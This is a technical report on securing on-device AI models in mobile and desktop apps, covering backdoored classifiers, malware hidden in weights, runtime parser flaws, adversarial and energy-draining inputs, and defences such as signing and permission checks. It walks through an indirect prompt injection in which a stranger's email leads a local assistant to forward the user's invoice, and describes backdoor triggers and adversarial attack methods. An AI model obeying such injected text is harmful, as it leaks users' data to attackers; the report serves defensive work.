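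Wei and colleagues collected 38,387 Android apps and extracted 89 models. They attacked the 11 image classifiers whose purpose and labels they could work out, and compared BARWM with three other backdoors. The table gives averages for the 11 models.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Share of marked pictures that set off the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.22% | – |
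| White square as trigger | 90.83% | 95.34% |
| Faint random noise as trigger | 90.98% | 95.64% |
| DeepPayload | 87.90% | 83.88% |
| BARWM | 91.15% | 96.38% |

The 12.5-point lead over DeepPayload is the paper's main result, but a plain white square in the corner did almost as well as BARWM, so the elaborate trigger is mostly useful for concealment. An accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. Five of the 11 models became more accurate after the attack, probably because the retraining included many new ordinary pictures. A retinal disease classifier went from 99.0% to 99.6%, and every marked picture fooled it. A team that compared the original and altered files by accuracy alone might choose the altered one.

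BARWM still requires the attacker to replace the model in the victim's app and mark the picture before the model receives it. Marking is easier with an uploaded file than with a live camera, and the tests used digital pictures.

*MalModel* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide ordinary malware in a model's weights. A 32-bit weight takes up four bytes, and the last ones barely affect its value. In one example, the first two bytes keep the weight between 0.03564 and 0.03589, whatever the other two contain. Overwriting the less important bytes made room for 2.09 megabytes of malware in a 4.73-megabyte model and reduced its accuracy only from 55.2% to 54.85%. Larger malware can ruin a small model. A 9.63-megabyte sample cut MobileNetV2's accuracy from 65.3% to 0.1%. A model with 8-bit weights has far less room for hidden data.

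Hua and colleagues tested seven malware samples. Between 22 and 38 of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal recognised each one in its original form, but none recognised any of them inside a model. The method worked on 24 of 58 real apps. Most of the failures came from limits of the tool, such as its inability to handle models with several inputs, but seven occurred because the apps had encrypted models or unusual file formats.

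The altered model can't run the malware by itself, so Hua and colleagues also changed the app's runtime to reassemble the malware and start it when a trigger appears, such as a blurred photograph. The attacker therefore needs the victim to install a whole repackaged app, and a check of the app's code could catch the changed runtime even if nobody examined the model. Users might also notice a slower start, since the largest sample raised one model's loading time from 0.8 to 7.7 seconds, although classifying a picture took at most 39 milliseconds longer.

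### Sixteen bytes in one of Apple's models

Agyemang and colleagues examined models that Apple ships with its operating systems. They collected 1,137 Core ML artifacts (models and standalone weight files) from six system images and two devices. They could read learned parameters in 368 of them without decrypting anything.

Part of that count depends on a loose test. For compiled models, the researchers sampled each weight file and counted it as readable if at least 95% of the sampled values were ordinary numbers within a very wide range. In total, 281 files with 370 mebibytes of data passed. In 43 of them, all the sampled values were identical, possibly because the sample contained only padding. Excluding them leaves 238 files and 177 mebibytes, less than half the data. The researchers give no stricter figure for the 368 artifacts, and they warn that sampling may also have missed readable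 weights in some quantised models.

The researchers also edited two models on a jailbroken virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. The first model chooses whether to group events together or show the most recent, and its weight file is 208 bytes. Overwriting four weights, or 16 bytes, flipped the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. The second model predicts whether someone will use a widget, and a 64-byte edit flipped its answer on every test input. The researchers found no check of the weights in the code they inspected.

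The edits required more than ordinary root access because Apple seals the part of storage that holds the operating system and checks the seal at startup. An attacker with root access on a normal iPhone can read these models but can't rewrite them. Restarting the test device restored the original predictions. Agyemang and colleagues argue that someone who controls the startup process could make an edit permanent, but they didn't demonstrate this. They also called the models directly and never saw an Apple service act on an altered prediction.

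The seal doesn't cover a model that an app downloads, so an attacker may need much less access to edit it than to edit one of Apple's. All 22 uncompiled model files from the iPad image matched their iPhone counterparts exactly, which also helps an attacker because an edit that works on one copy of a file should work on the others.

An attacker can sometimes make a model give a wrong answer without altering it. Agyemang and colleagues tested Apple's filter for text messages, which separates promotional messages from transactional ones such as delivery notices. The Indian-English model classified all 20 test messages correctly. It got 13 wrong after the researchers inserted invisible characters between the letters. Replacing Latin letters with similar-looking Cyrillic ones changed half the answers.

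A second model sorts the transactional messages into categories such as orders and finance. It reads the same text as the first, so it isn't an independent check, and both models kept their original answers on only two of the 20 messages. The US-English model changed its answer on 14 of 20 messages, but that result may not apply to real iPhones because Apple's text-conversion step was missing from the files and the researchers had to invent a substitute.

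The filters also labelled eight or nine of the ten phishing messages as transactional before anyone had disguised them. That is a poor result for a fraud filter, though the categories suggest Apple built it to catch advertising. The researchers recorded the models' labels but didn't check where the messages would have appeared on a phone. All these rates are rough because the test used only 20 ordinary messages and ten phishing ones.

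### Whether Apple was right to decline the reports

Agyemang and colleagues reported three issues to Apple: a crash, internal build identifiers in shipped models, and an internal storage address in one model's description. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none of the issues crossed a security boundary, which is a separation the system is supposed to enforce, such as the one between two apps' data.

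Apple has good reasons for its decision, and the researchers agree with it. The crash happens when an app loads Apple's hand-gesture model, and in Apple's words "it only crashes your own application process", which any app can already do to itself. The faulty code reads past the end of a file, but the researchers found no way to use this to read or change other data. The storage address led nowhere when they tested it.

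The argument against Apple is that one of its system services also uses the hand-gesture model to analyse videos, so a stranger's video that could crash the service would affect someone else. The service didn't crash when the researchers tested it with a video of hands, or during the 13.7 hours they later watched it run. The build identifiers might help someone link releases or spot unannounced models, but that threatens commercial secrecy more than user safety. On this evidence, Apple's judgement seems right for all three.

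The researchers didn't report the 16-byte edit to Apple because it requires control of the device, so Apple made no judgement about it. A platform company can reasonably say that an attacker with that much control has already defeated its protections. An operator that relies on results from customers' phones can't dismiss the problem so easily, because the customer may be the attacker.

### The runtime reads files that someone else wrote

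A model file specifies how many blocks of weights it contains, how large they are and where they begin. If the runtime uses those values without checking them, a malformed file can make it read or write the wrong part of memory. The hand-gesture crash is an example, and Apple supplied both the model and the runtime.

One common cause is integer overflow. Suppose a program stores a size in a counter that only goes up to 255. A file declares two blocks of 200 and 100 bytes, and the total of 300 wraps round to 44. The program reserves 44 bytes, then copies in both blocks and overwrites the adjacent memory. Real counters go much higher, but whoever writes the file can choose sizes large enough to overflow them.

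OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records an overflow of this kind in the code llama.cpp uses to read GGUF files. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability.) Overwriting memory can crash a program and sometimes lets an attacker run code. The developers fixed the overflow, but *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a similar error in the same source file that the fix missed. A team that installed the first fix in July 2025 therefore still had a vulnerable parser when the second record appeared in March 2026.

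The second fix is in build b8146. GCVE (2026) lists a third overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF code, also from March 2026, with a fix in build b7824. Build numbers rise over time, so b8146 or later should include both fixes.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes a different parsing error in Ollama. Versions before 0.17.1 accepted a file whose stated data size was larger than its actual data size. While quantising the model, the server read past the end of the data and copied other parts of its memory into the new file. That memory could include access keys, system prompts and other people's conversations. An attacker could then have the server upload the file to a computer they chose. Ollama didn't require a login for either step.

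GitLab rates this flaw critical, at 9.1 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that Ollama accepts only local connections by default, which limits the risk. Both warn about servers that people have opened to a network. The default setting still lets other programs on the same computer connect, which matters when several people share that computer.

Ollama's updater for Windows had two more flaws. *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), an advisory from the Polish security response team CERT Polska, reports that the updater didn't verify the programs it downloaded. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, the updater called a signature-checking function that did nothing. The Mac version checked signatures properly. The second flaw let the update server's reply determine where the downloaded file was saved. NVD warns that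 an attacker who could influence that reply could place a program in the folder whose programs Windows runs at startup.

CERT Polska lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable, so someone who installed 0.17.1 to fix the memory leak would still have had the faulty updater. The last version in an advisory may just be the newest one tested, so the team should look for a stated fix before relying on a later release.

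### Recording where a model came from

A provenance record should include the hashes from before and after each conversion, the tool used and its settings. If the tool always produces the same output from the same input, a colleague can repeat the conversion on a second computer and compare the hashes. Someone who altered the model on the build server would then have to make the same change on the second computer to avoid detection.

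The record shows who supplied a model but not whether the model has a backdoor, because a backdoored model from its real publisher would still have a perfect record. The full record should also stay with the operator rather than in the app. Agyemang and colleagues found internal build identifiers in all 166 of Apple's models in the newer compiled format, but an app needs only a version number for the operator to look up the rest.

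The file format limits what a malicious supplier can do. Some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when opened, so a team should avoid them or convert such files on an isolated computer with no credentials. GGUF and safetensors avoid this danger because they are designed to store data, but a data-only format still needs a careful parser, as the llama.cpp flaws show. An app that uses only the operator's models should also reject files from any other source, which removes most chances to exploit a parser.

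### Signing the model and checking it at load

A hash can detect even a 16-byte edit if the app has a trustworthy copy of the correct hash. For a bundled model, the developer can put the hash in the app's code. For a later download, the operator signs a list of files and their hashes with a private key, and the app checks the signature with the matching public key. The private key shouldn't be on the download server, because someone who breaks into the server could then replace the model and sign the replacement.

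The signed list has to cover everything that affects the result. Wei and colleagues found that apps often keep a classifier's labels in a separate text file. Swapping two lines in that file could turn "benign" into "melanoma" without changing the model's weights. Tokenisers, prompt templates and preprocessing settings belong on the list for the same reason.

On a desktop, another program may replace the file after the app checks it but before the app loads it. The app should therefore load the bytes it checked instead of opening the file again.

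The time needed to hash a model depends on its size. If a device hashes 1 gigabyte per second, a 5-megabyte classifier takes 5 milliseconds and a 2-gigabyte language model takes two seconds. To avoid that wait, the operator can divide the larger file into 500 pieces of 4 megabytes and sign a list of their hashes, so the app can check each piece as it loads. At 32 bytes per hash, the list is only 16 kilobytes.

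More elaborate schemes can add more overhead. Huang and colleagues report that MMGuard, which combines a hash check with weights that work only in the right app, added an average of 449 milliseconds to startup and worked on 37 of 43 apps. Agyemang and colleagues believe a plain hash check at load would have caught all of their edits with little overhead.

A model that trains on the device will fail a simple hash check after its first update. Core ML allows on-device training, and three of the Apple models in the study were marked as trainable. The operator can keep the signed model unchanged and store what it learns in a separate file. That file needs its own limits because its correct hash can't be determined in advance.

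The Windows updater is a good reason to test these checks with bad files. A reviewer who only confirmed that the updater called its signature-checking function would have approved it. Trying to install an update with one byte changed would have exposed the problem.

### Refusing old versions

A signature stays valid after the operator finds a fault. An attacker who controls a download can send last year's model, and the app will accept it because the operator really did sign it. To prevent this, the signed list should include a version number, and the app should remember the highest number it has accepted:

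accept the model only if its signature is valid and its version ≥ the highest version accepted so far.

Sometimes the operator itself needs to go back to an older model. If version 7 misses a type of melanoma, the operator can re-release version 6's weights as version 8. Deleting the app may erase the version number it has stored, so any server the app contacts should also send the lowest version that the server accepts.

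An attacker can also block updates, which leaves the app with an old model and no sign that a newer one exists. An expiry date in the signed list limits how long this works, but it also disables the feature for honest users who stay offline too long. A translation app for travellers therefore needs a longer expiry period than an app that checks payments.

### Containing and patching the runtime

The app may already contain another parser error, so the runtime should have access to as little as possible. The app can run it in a separate process that receives an input and returns an output, with no network access, account credentials or user files. An attacker who exploits the parser then has to escape from that process to reach anything else. Ollama's leak would have been less serious if the process reading the model hadn't also held keys and other users' conversations. Separation requires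 some memory and development time, and giving the process access to the graphics chip may still let an attacker escape the sandbox.

Many desktop apps don't need a local port. They can load the runtime as a library, or communicate with it through a private operating system channel that websites can't reach. If an app does need a port, it can create a random password each time it starts and require that password with every request. It should also switch off functions it doesn't use. For example, an assistant that only answers questions doesn't need to import or upload models, the two functions involved in the Ollama leak.

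The team also has to know who patches each runtime. Apple updates Core ML with the operating system, but a copy of llama.cpp inside an app stays at the same build until the operator releases an app update. If the app connects to an Ollama server that the user installed, it can check the server's version and refuse to send private documents to one with known flaws. The reported version could be false, but most users have no reason to fake it.

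### Why the owner can remove the check

A check inside an app comes down to one comparison:

if hash(model file) = expected hash, load the model; otherwise, stop.

An owner who can rewrite the app can replace the expected hash, delete the comparison or make the app load the model even if the check fails. On a rooted phone, they can leave the files alone and change the answer in memory. A signature has the same weakness, because the owner can swap the public key for their own. Huang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for MMGuard and similar schemes, because all the checks run in software the attacker can modify.

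The check still works against malware that can write to the model's folder but can't change the app.

Sending the hash to a server doesn't solve the problem, because an altered app can report the correct hash. Even if the server sends a fresh random number and requests the hash of that number combined with the model file, the owner can keep the original model to answer the server and use the altered one for everything else, so a correct answer proves only that the owner has the original file.

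Attestation gives the server better evidence. If it shows that the genuine app is running on an unmodified system, that is also some evidence that the app's own hash check ran. An owner who can hide a rooted phone from attestation can still defeat both checks.

For some features, the server can check the result itself. Suppose an app reads the total from a photograph of a receipt and claims a refund. The server can ask for a random 5% of the photographs and run its own copy of the model on them. Someone who submits k false totals with genuine photographs gets caught at least once with probability

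1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is about 64% for 20 claims and 95% for 60. The server should allow for small differences between chips. It also has to demand the photograph only after the app has sent the total, because otherwise the owner could behave honestly whenever a check was coming.

This won't catch a forged receipt, and it gives up some of the privacy of running the model locally. For the age check, the operator would have to collect photographs of faces, which it may have promised not to do. The operator could instead ask for different evidence of age before allowing anything risky.

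## Handling inputs that mislead the model or its agent

An attacker can make an app give a wrong answer by altering the input, even if the model file passes every check. For a classifier, the altered input is called an adversarial example. OWASP lists this attack as ML01, and NIST calls it evasion. For a language model, the altered input is usually text that contains instructions. A misled assistant may send a message or delete a file, as well as give a wrong answer.

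### How the weights make a misleading picture easier to find

Imagine a very simple picture filter. It multiplies each of a picture's 150,528 colour values by a weight, adds up the results and blurs the picture if the total is above 0. Suppose that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and that a harmless picture scores −1. An attacker who knows the weights can change every colour value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by

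150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5,

so the filter blurs the picture. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.004. A person would hardly notice either change.

A neural network isn't a simple sum, so the best direction shifts as the picture changes. Attackers therefore take many small steps and compute the gradient again before each one. In a common method called projected gradient descent, each step is

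new x = x + α × sign(∇ₓL),

where x is the picture, L measures the model's error, α is the step size and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change. After each step, the attacker brings every colour value back to within a set distance, ε, of the original.

*Breaking SafetyCore* used this method against the Android service that blurs nude pictures in Google Messages. The researchers, who work for the vendor Skyld AI, found the model in an unencrypted file. The model produced four numbers, some of which rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, and the researchers used this pattern to choose an error measure. They then altered three harmless pictures, and Google Messages blurred all three.

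The researchers say the same method can hide any explicit picture from the filter, because every Android device has the same model. The method should work for this, but they published no example for ethical reasons, and three pictures are too few to show that it works on any picture. They also had to save the pictures without lossy compression, because JPEG removes part of the change. An altered picture may no longer mislead the filter after Google updates the model.

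An unusual file format gives little lasting protection. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reported that nobody could yet turn a TFLite model back into a form that computes gradients. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) presented REOM, a tool that does this for most TFLite models. The SafetyCore researchers used REOM, which also turned the quantised weights back into ordinary numbers.

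An attacker may not need the app's own weights. Many developers retrain part of a public model, and the result still responds to much the same patterns as the original. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) looked for public models that closely resembled those in ten Android apps, and used them to mislead all ten. *Smart App Attack* (2022) developed the idea further and demonstrated it on apps that recognise skin cancer, traffic signs and cash. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, this attack succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. Encrypting a retrained model therefore doesn't protect it from adversarial examples if an attacker can guess which public model it came from.

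### What tests on Android apps found

Deng and colleagues carried out the largest of these tests. They collected 62,583 Android apps between May 2020 and October 2021 and found 245 different models in 568 of them. Their tool, AdvDroid, found each model, worked out its input format and the meaning of its outputs, then tried up to nine known attacks. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 6% of its range. The researchers counted a model as defeated if one attack succeeded on at least 80% of the test pictures.

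| How the researchers could reach the model | Models | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to attack as found | 21 | 16 |
| Only after working out its input or output | 156 | 80 |
| Only after copying it from memory | 27 | 7 |
| Only by sending queries through the app | 41 | 13 |
| Total | 245 | 116 |

Existing attacks defeated only 16 models, or 6.5%, without extra work. AdvDroid raised this to 47%, mostly by identifying how to prepare the input images and interpret the outputs. The remaining models weren't necessarily robust. For instance, some apps required a licence that the researchers couldn't get, so they couldn't query those models. The 80% threshold also meant that a model fooled by 75% of the images counted as undefeated.

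The study also tested quantised models. At the largest change tested, attacks succeeded 5–10% less often on them than on the original versions, but the strongest attack's success rate fell by only 1–2%. The SafetyCore researchers saw no significant difference between the quantised model and their reconstruction of it. A team shouldn't record quantisation as a control.

Deng and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send inputs to the victim but couldn't alter the victim's phone. In one case, they attacked the model that a dashboard camera app uses to recognise traffic lights. They couldn't read the model, but the app set no limit on queries, so they sent it 50,000 and trained an imitation. They then used the imitation to make ten misleading pictures, eight of which also fooled the original.

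### An attack on the code that prepares the picture

*Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes the preprocessing code between the picture and the model, without altering either one. Many Android apps use Google's ML Kit, which needs each picture's height, width and rotation. If the altered code marks every photograph as upside down, a face detector may stop finding faces.

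The researchers downloaded 1,046 apps from Google Play and found 517 that used TFLite. Of these, 320 also used ML Kit, and the researchers inserted their code into 261 of those 320 (81.56%). This percentage only measures how often they could insert the code, although the paper calls it the share of apps "successfully attacked". They demonstrated the effect on two apps, in which face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working. In a separate test on Google's sample code, larger values for height and width slowed detection.

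The attacker has to persuade someone to install the altered app, so this is a tampering attack. Checking the model file won't catch it because the model hasn't changed. Hiding the names in the app's code didn't stop it either, since the researchers could search for the fixed numbers the code uses. The operator needs a check that covers the whole app, such as attestation before a server accepts the result.

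Later research has mostly made attacks easier to prepare. Besides REOM, Huang and colleagues describe TIM, a tool that rebuilds a model and its surrounding code in a form suitable for gradient attacks. Their 2026 taxonomy still includes only one preprocessing attack, the one from Sang and colleagues' study.

An attacker who targets someone else's app still has to get the altered input into it. This is easier when the app filters pictures sent by strangers or uses a camera to read road signs. In an age check, the attacker is the user and can supply the misleading picture directly.

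### What training, input checks and a second signal can do

Deng and colleagues tried three general defences on 20 models from real apps.

| Defence | How it works | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on misleading pictures with the right labels | 37.5% fewer successful attacks on average | 2.8 hours of training |
| Input transformation | Compresses or slightly scrambles each picture first | 17.0% fewer | 0.03 seconds per picture |
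| Detection | A second program looks for altered pictures | Scores of 82.1% and 71.5% for two methods | 1.2 hours of training, then 0.5 seconds per picture |

Adversarial training is the best choice for a model inside an app because the protection is in the weights, so the owner can't remove it by deleting a line of code. Most attacks still worked after adversarial training, however, and it can make the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. The team should therefore measure both the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary pictures before release. Retraining against one published misleading picture achieves little, because an attacker with the weights can make another in minutes.

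Transforming inputs, such as by compressing them, adds almost no overhead and may stop an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who has unpacked the app can apply the same compression at each step of developing an attack and look for a change that still misleads the model afterward.

A detection score of 82.1% is the chance that the detector rates a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, not the share of attacks caught. Such a detector might catch 75% of altered pictures and wrongly flag 25% of ordinary ones. If 10 pictures in 10,000 are altered, it would then catch seven or eight and raise about 2,500 false alarms. An app can't block pictures on that basis, though it could ask the user to take another photograph.

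A second check on the server helps if it doesn't depend on the same model. An identical copy would give the same wrong answer for the same picture. Suppose altered pictures fool the phone's model 90% of the time, and 30% of those also fool a different model on the server. If the server accepts a result only when both models give the same one, the attacker's success rate falls to 27%. The attacker also can't read the server's model, and the operator can limit the number of attempts.

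The picture then has to leave the phone, which a feature like SafetyCore is designed to avoid. But the signal can come from something else. For example, a messaging app could blur every picture from an unknown sender until the recipient chooses to see it. This reduces the harm when the classifier is wrong, though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

### Inputs that drain the battery or waste time

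Some inputs leave the answer roughly correct but make the model do much more computation. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls these sponge examples. Models that generate output one token at a time are the most vulnerable, because every extra token requires another run of the model.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on three public translation systems. Changing one character or token made them take between 85% and 3,153% longer on an ordinary processor. On a mobile device, translating the altered texts used more than 30 times as much battery as translating normal ones. The change made the model keep generating text until it reached its length limit. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a normal translation. The survey also reports that small changes to sound recordings made speech recognition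 up to 40 times slower.

Measurements on phones support the explanation. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) found that writing the output takes far more time and energy than reading the prompt. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt's phrasing affects energy use largely through the number of tokens, while more demanding prompts mainly raise the energy per token.

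The operator can therefore prevent most of the damage with a sensible length limit. If a 20-token message normally produces a 20-token translation, a limit of 600 tokens allows 30 times the normal output, while a limit of twice the message's length plus 20 tokens allows only three times the normal output. A chat assistant needs more room, but the app can pause a long reply and ask the user whether to continue. *EnerInfer* (2026) cites an average reading speed of 4.8 tokens per second, so 600 tokens take about two minutes to read.

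Retrieved documents can trigger the same problem. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes planting text in the material a programming assistant looks up. In one example, the model wrote two correct lines of code, then kept adding unnecessary ones until it reached its limit. The researchers measured energy on server graphics chips, so their figures don't apply to a laptop, but a desktop assistant that searches other people's code has the same weakness.

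A length limit protects classifiers less, because they usually do a fixed amount of work per picture. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, attacked these models during training. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and the poisoned model produces fewer zeros. Huang and colleagues point out that the attack has no effect on chips that don't skip zeros. The operator can test for the attack by comparing the energy use of the old and new models on several phones before release.

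Text classifiers can slow down as well. Agyemang and colleagues found that invisible characters made Apple's message filter 1.7 times slower, though the delay was only 21 milliseconds. A time limit handles more serious cases, but when a security filter reaches it, the app has to treat the input as unchecked. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the filter by slowing it down.

### From a stranger's message to a tool call

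In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the assistant. Google (2025) describes attackers who hide instructions in data that an AI system is likely to retrieve. With a local email assistant, the attack might go like this:

1. A stranger sends an email that includes text meant for the assistant, such as a request to forward the user's latest invoice.
2. The user asks for a summary of the day's email, and the app fetches the message. The user may never open it.
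3. The app combines its own instructions, the user's request and the email into one prompt.
4. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. It has learned to follow instructions, but nothing in its structure forces it to ignore those in the email.
5. The model produces a tool call, which is a piece of text with the name of a function and the values to use, such as a recipient and an attachment.
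6. The app's code reads the tool call and sends the invoice from the user's account.
7. The model then writes an ordinary summary, so the user sees nothing unusual.

No step requires the model's weights, a rooted phone or an altered app. The operator has the most control at the sixth step, where ordinary program code either carries out the call or rejects it.

An assistant may also read text that people don't usually think of as a document. AI CERTs, a secondary source, reports that the security company SafeBreach told Google in August 2025 that text in Android notifications could make Gemini use smart-home functions and change its memory. The team's map should therefore include notifications, calendar invitations, file names and text in pictures, if the assistant reads them.

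### Local and server-hosted language models

| | Model on a server | Model on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | The user can't remove them | A stranger can't remove them, but the device's owner can |
| Updates | The provider can change a filter for everyone at once | Users need a new version of the app, browser or operating system, unless the app can download a new filter |
| Logging | The provider can spot the same attack on many accounts | There is usually no central record |
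| The attacker's practice | The provider can see and limit queries | The attacker can test wording offline on an identical model |

Google provides the defences for its hosted Gemini centrally. A local assistant can use the same kinds of filter, but each one uses memory and battery power.

Many assistants use both local and server models. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) describes a local model with about three billion parameters for basic tasks and larger models on Apple's servers for complicated ones. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists prompt injection among the risks Apple works to reduce. An operator whose app switches between models should test injections against each, because an injection that fails against one model may work against another.

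Evidence is mixed on whether small models resist injection worse than large ones. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 language models in 41,824 runs, using 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. A substantial share of the attacks worked, and greater capability didn't by itself make a model resistant. Filters designed for harmful chat messages did poorly against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Models also rarely refused openly, so an app can't detect attacks by counting refusals.

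*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared two smaller hosted models, with 20 runs for each condition. GPT-4o-mini followed neutrally worded instructions in 5 of the 18 runs in which it read them. When the attacker's text used a persona, it followed them in 15 of 19. Claude Haiku read the instructions in 11 runs and never followed them, but that is too few runs to show that it resists reliably. These results show how much wording and the choice of model matter, but because both models run on servers, they don't show how well an assistant running on a phone would resist.

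Small models also make mistakes without an attacker. Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, gave Chrome's built-in Gemini Nano 840 standard tool-calling tasks, and it got 86% right. In 240 of the tasks, none of the available tools suited the request. The model correctly called nothing in 75% of these and invented a plausible call in the other 60 or so. An app that carries out every call would therefore act on these mistakes.

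Fleshman and Lucas's main finding is that malware already on a computer can misuse a browser's built-in model. The attacker uses the model rather than targeting it, so this threat belongs more in the computer's security plan than in an app's threat register.

### Android's guidance when the user controls the app

Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate AI risks in your app* covers three risks of generative AI, with a description of each from OWASP. Each risk has a separate page of measures: *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* and *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*.

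The pages don't sort the measures by attacker, so the table shows how well each one works against a stranger and against an owner who alters the app.

| Measure | Against a stranger's text | Against an owner who alters the app |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the assistant's role and limits in the system prompt | Helps, but some attacks still work | Fails |
| Put markers around untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Helps, but some attacks still work | Fails |
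| Check that the output has the expected form | Holds for the form, not for false content | Fails |
| Convert code in the output so that the app displays it | Holds | Fails, but mostly harms the owner |
| Hide card numbers, keys and similar patterns in the output | Misses data written in another form | Fails |
| Give the model as little data as possible | Holds | Holds only for data that never reaches the device |
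| Offer few, narrow tools and request few permissions | Holds | Fails |
| Ask the user before risky actions | Mostly holds, if the user reads the question | Fails, because the owner can say yes or remove it |
| Check every request on the server against the user's own rights | Holds for anything the user may not do | Holds |
| Use Firebase App Check to identify the genuine app | Doesn't apply, because the app is genuine | Helps until the owner gets round it |

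A measure marked "fails" can still protect honest users from strangers.

If an email contains the marker that the app uses to end untrusted text, the rest of the email appears to come from the app. Android Developers therefore recommends escaping any such marker in the text, which means changing it so that it no longer counts as one. This stops the email from imitating the app, but the model may still follow instructions inside the marked section.

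An output check works best when few outputs are valid. If a function sorts emails into "urgent", "normal" and "advertising", the app can reject every other answer, so the most an attacker can do is cause a wrong label. An attacker can do much more with a free-form summary, because a false sentence has the same form as a true one.

The guidance also recommends on-device models for highly sensitive data because they can process the data without sending them off the device. This removes the risk of a leak from the model provider's server. However, an assistant with an email tool could still send the data to an attacker, so the operator shouldn't count on-device processing as protection against injection.

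### Why permissions matter more than the wording of the prompt

*INFUSE* found that stricter instructions were the most effective single defence it tested, although they affected some models' usefulness more than others. An operator should therefore write the prompt carefully, but better wording only lowers the probability of a successful attack. If an attacker emails 100,000 users of the same assistant and stricter wording cuts the success rate from 50% to 5%, the attacker still steals invoices from 5,000 people. If the assistant has no function that sends attachments, the same attack yields no invoices, whatever the model writes.

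For this reason, the rules about what an assistant may do belong in program code. Before carrying out a tool call, the code can check:

- whether the user's request needs this tool at all;
- whether the recipient, file or amount is within fixed limits;
- whether the assistant has already made too many calls for this request;
- whether it has read a stranger's text since the user's last instruction.

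The last check applies to assistants that can read private data, read text from strangers and send data out, because an attacker could use this combination to steal the data. The app can allow any two of these abilities freely and restrict the third. For example, once the assistant has opened an email from outside the user's contacts, the code could block it from sending any message the user hasn't specifically approved. This would slow some legitimate requests, such as "reply to everyone who wrote today".

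Confirmation works only if the user can tell what they are approving. The app should build the question from the tool call and show the actual recipient, attachment or price. If the model writes the question, a successful injection may make it describe the theft of an invoice as a routine reply. Frequent questions also train people to press "yes", so the app should ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as paying, deleting or sending something to a new recipient.

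The server should also run its own checks on tools that act on the operator's side. For a refund, it should confirm that the order belongs to the signed-in user, that the refund is no larger than the price and that the order has not already been refunded. These checks give the same result whether the request came from a user, a misled model, a malicious email or an altered app. The Android Developers site also advises against relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

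Even this check can't recognise a call that the user is allowed to make but doesn't want. A bank's server can't tell from the request alone whether a €200 payment to a new recipient came from the user's instructions or from text in an email. The server can ask for approval on a screen that the assistant can't operate, or delay the first payment to a new recipient. The bank may be able to cancel a delayed payment, but an operator can't recall a private document once the assistant has sent it to a stranger. The app should therefore block that action, or ask the user to confirm it, before the data leave the device.

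## Building one threat register and testing the app against it

By this stage, a team has findings from OWASP's lists, attack paths from ATLAS and classifications from NIST, and many of them describe the same problems. The team can combine them in one threat register by giving each attack path, defined by one attacker, one route and one result, its own row. It can then label each row with the matching framework entries.

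### One row for each attack path

The team can work in this order:

1. Describe each path in a plain sentence without framework terms, such as "a competitor copies our model out of the app".
2. Add every entry from OWASP, ATLAS, ATT&CK and NIST that fits the path.
3. Merge two rows if the attacker, route and result are the same, but keep them apart if a control could stop one and not the other.
4. Go back through each framework. For every entry without a row, add a path or write down why the entry doesn't apply.
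5. Give each row an asset, a control, a test, an owner and a note of the remaining risk.

OWASP has already done part of the matching. Its GenAI Security Project says the 2026 LLM list links its risks to NIST, ATLAS, the agentic list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses.

Some cells in the register will stay empty because the frameworks don't fully overlap. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's Top 10 and found substantial but uneven agreement. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the case studies, and OWASP's list didn't capture some of the attackers' preparations. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 threats from research papers, ATLAS and a database of AI incidents, and reported several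 that ATLAS didn't cover. A language model extracted the details, so the findings need some caution. When no entry fits a threat, a team should write "none" in the cell instead of the nearest number.

### Promon's list of 49 threats

*AI security threat model* (Tkachenko, 2025) lists threats to AI in mobile and desktop apps, drawing on OWASP, MITRE and NIST. Tkachenko wrote it for Promon, a company that sells app protection software. The list has 16 threats to the device, 10 to the model, 14 to the application and 9 to AI agents. Each entry describes the attack, its consequences, its target, the security property it violates (such as confidentiality) and who is responsible for preventing it.

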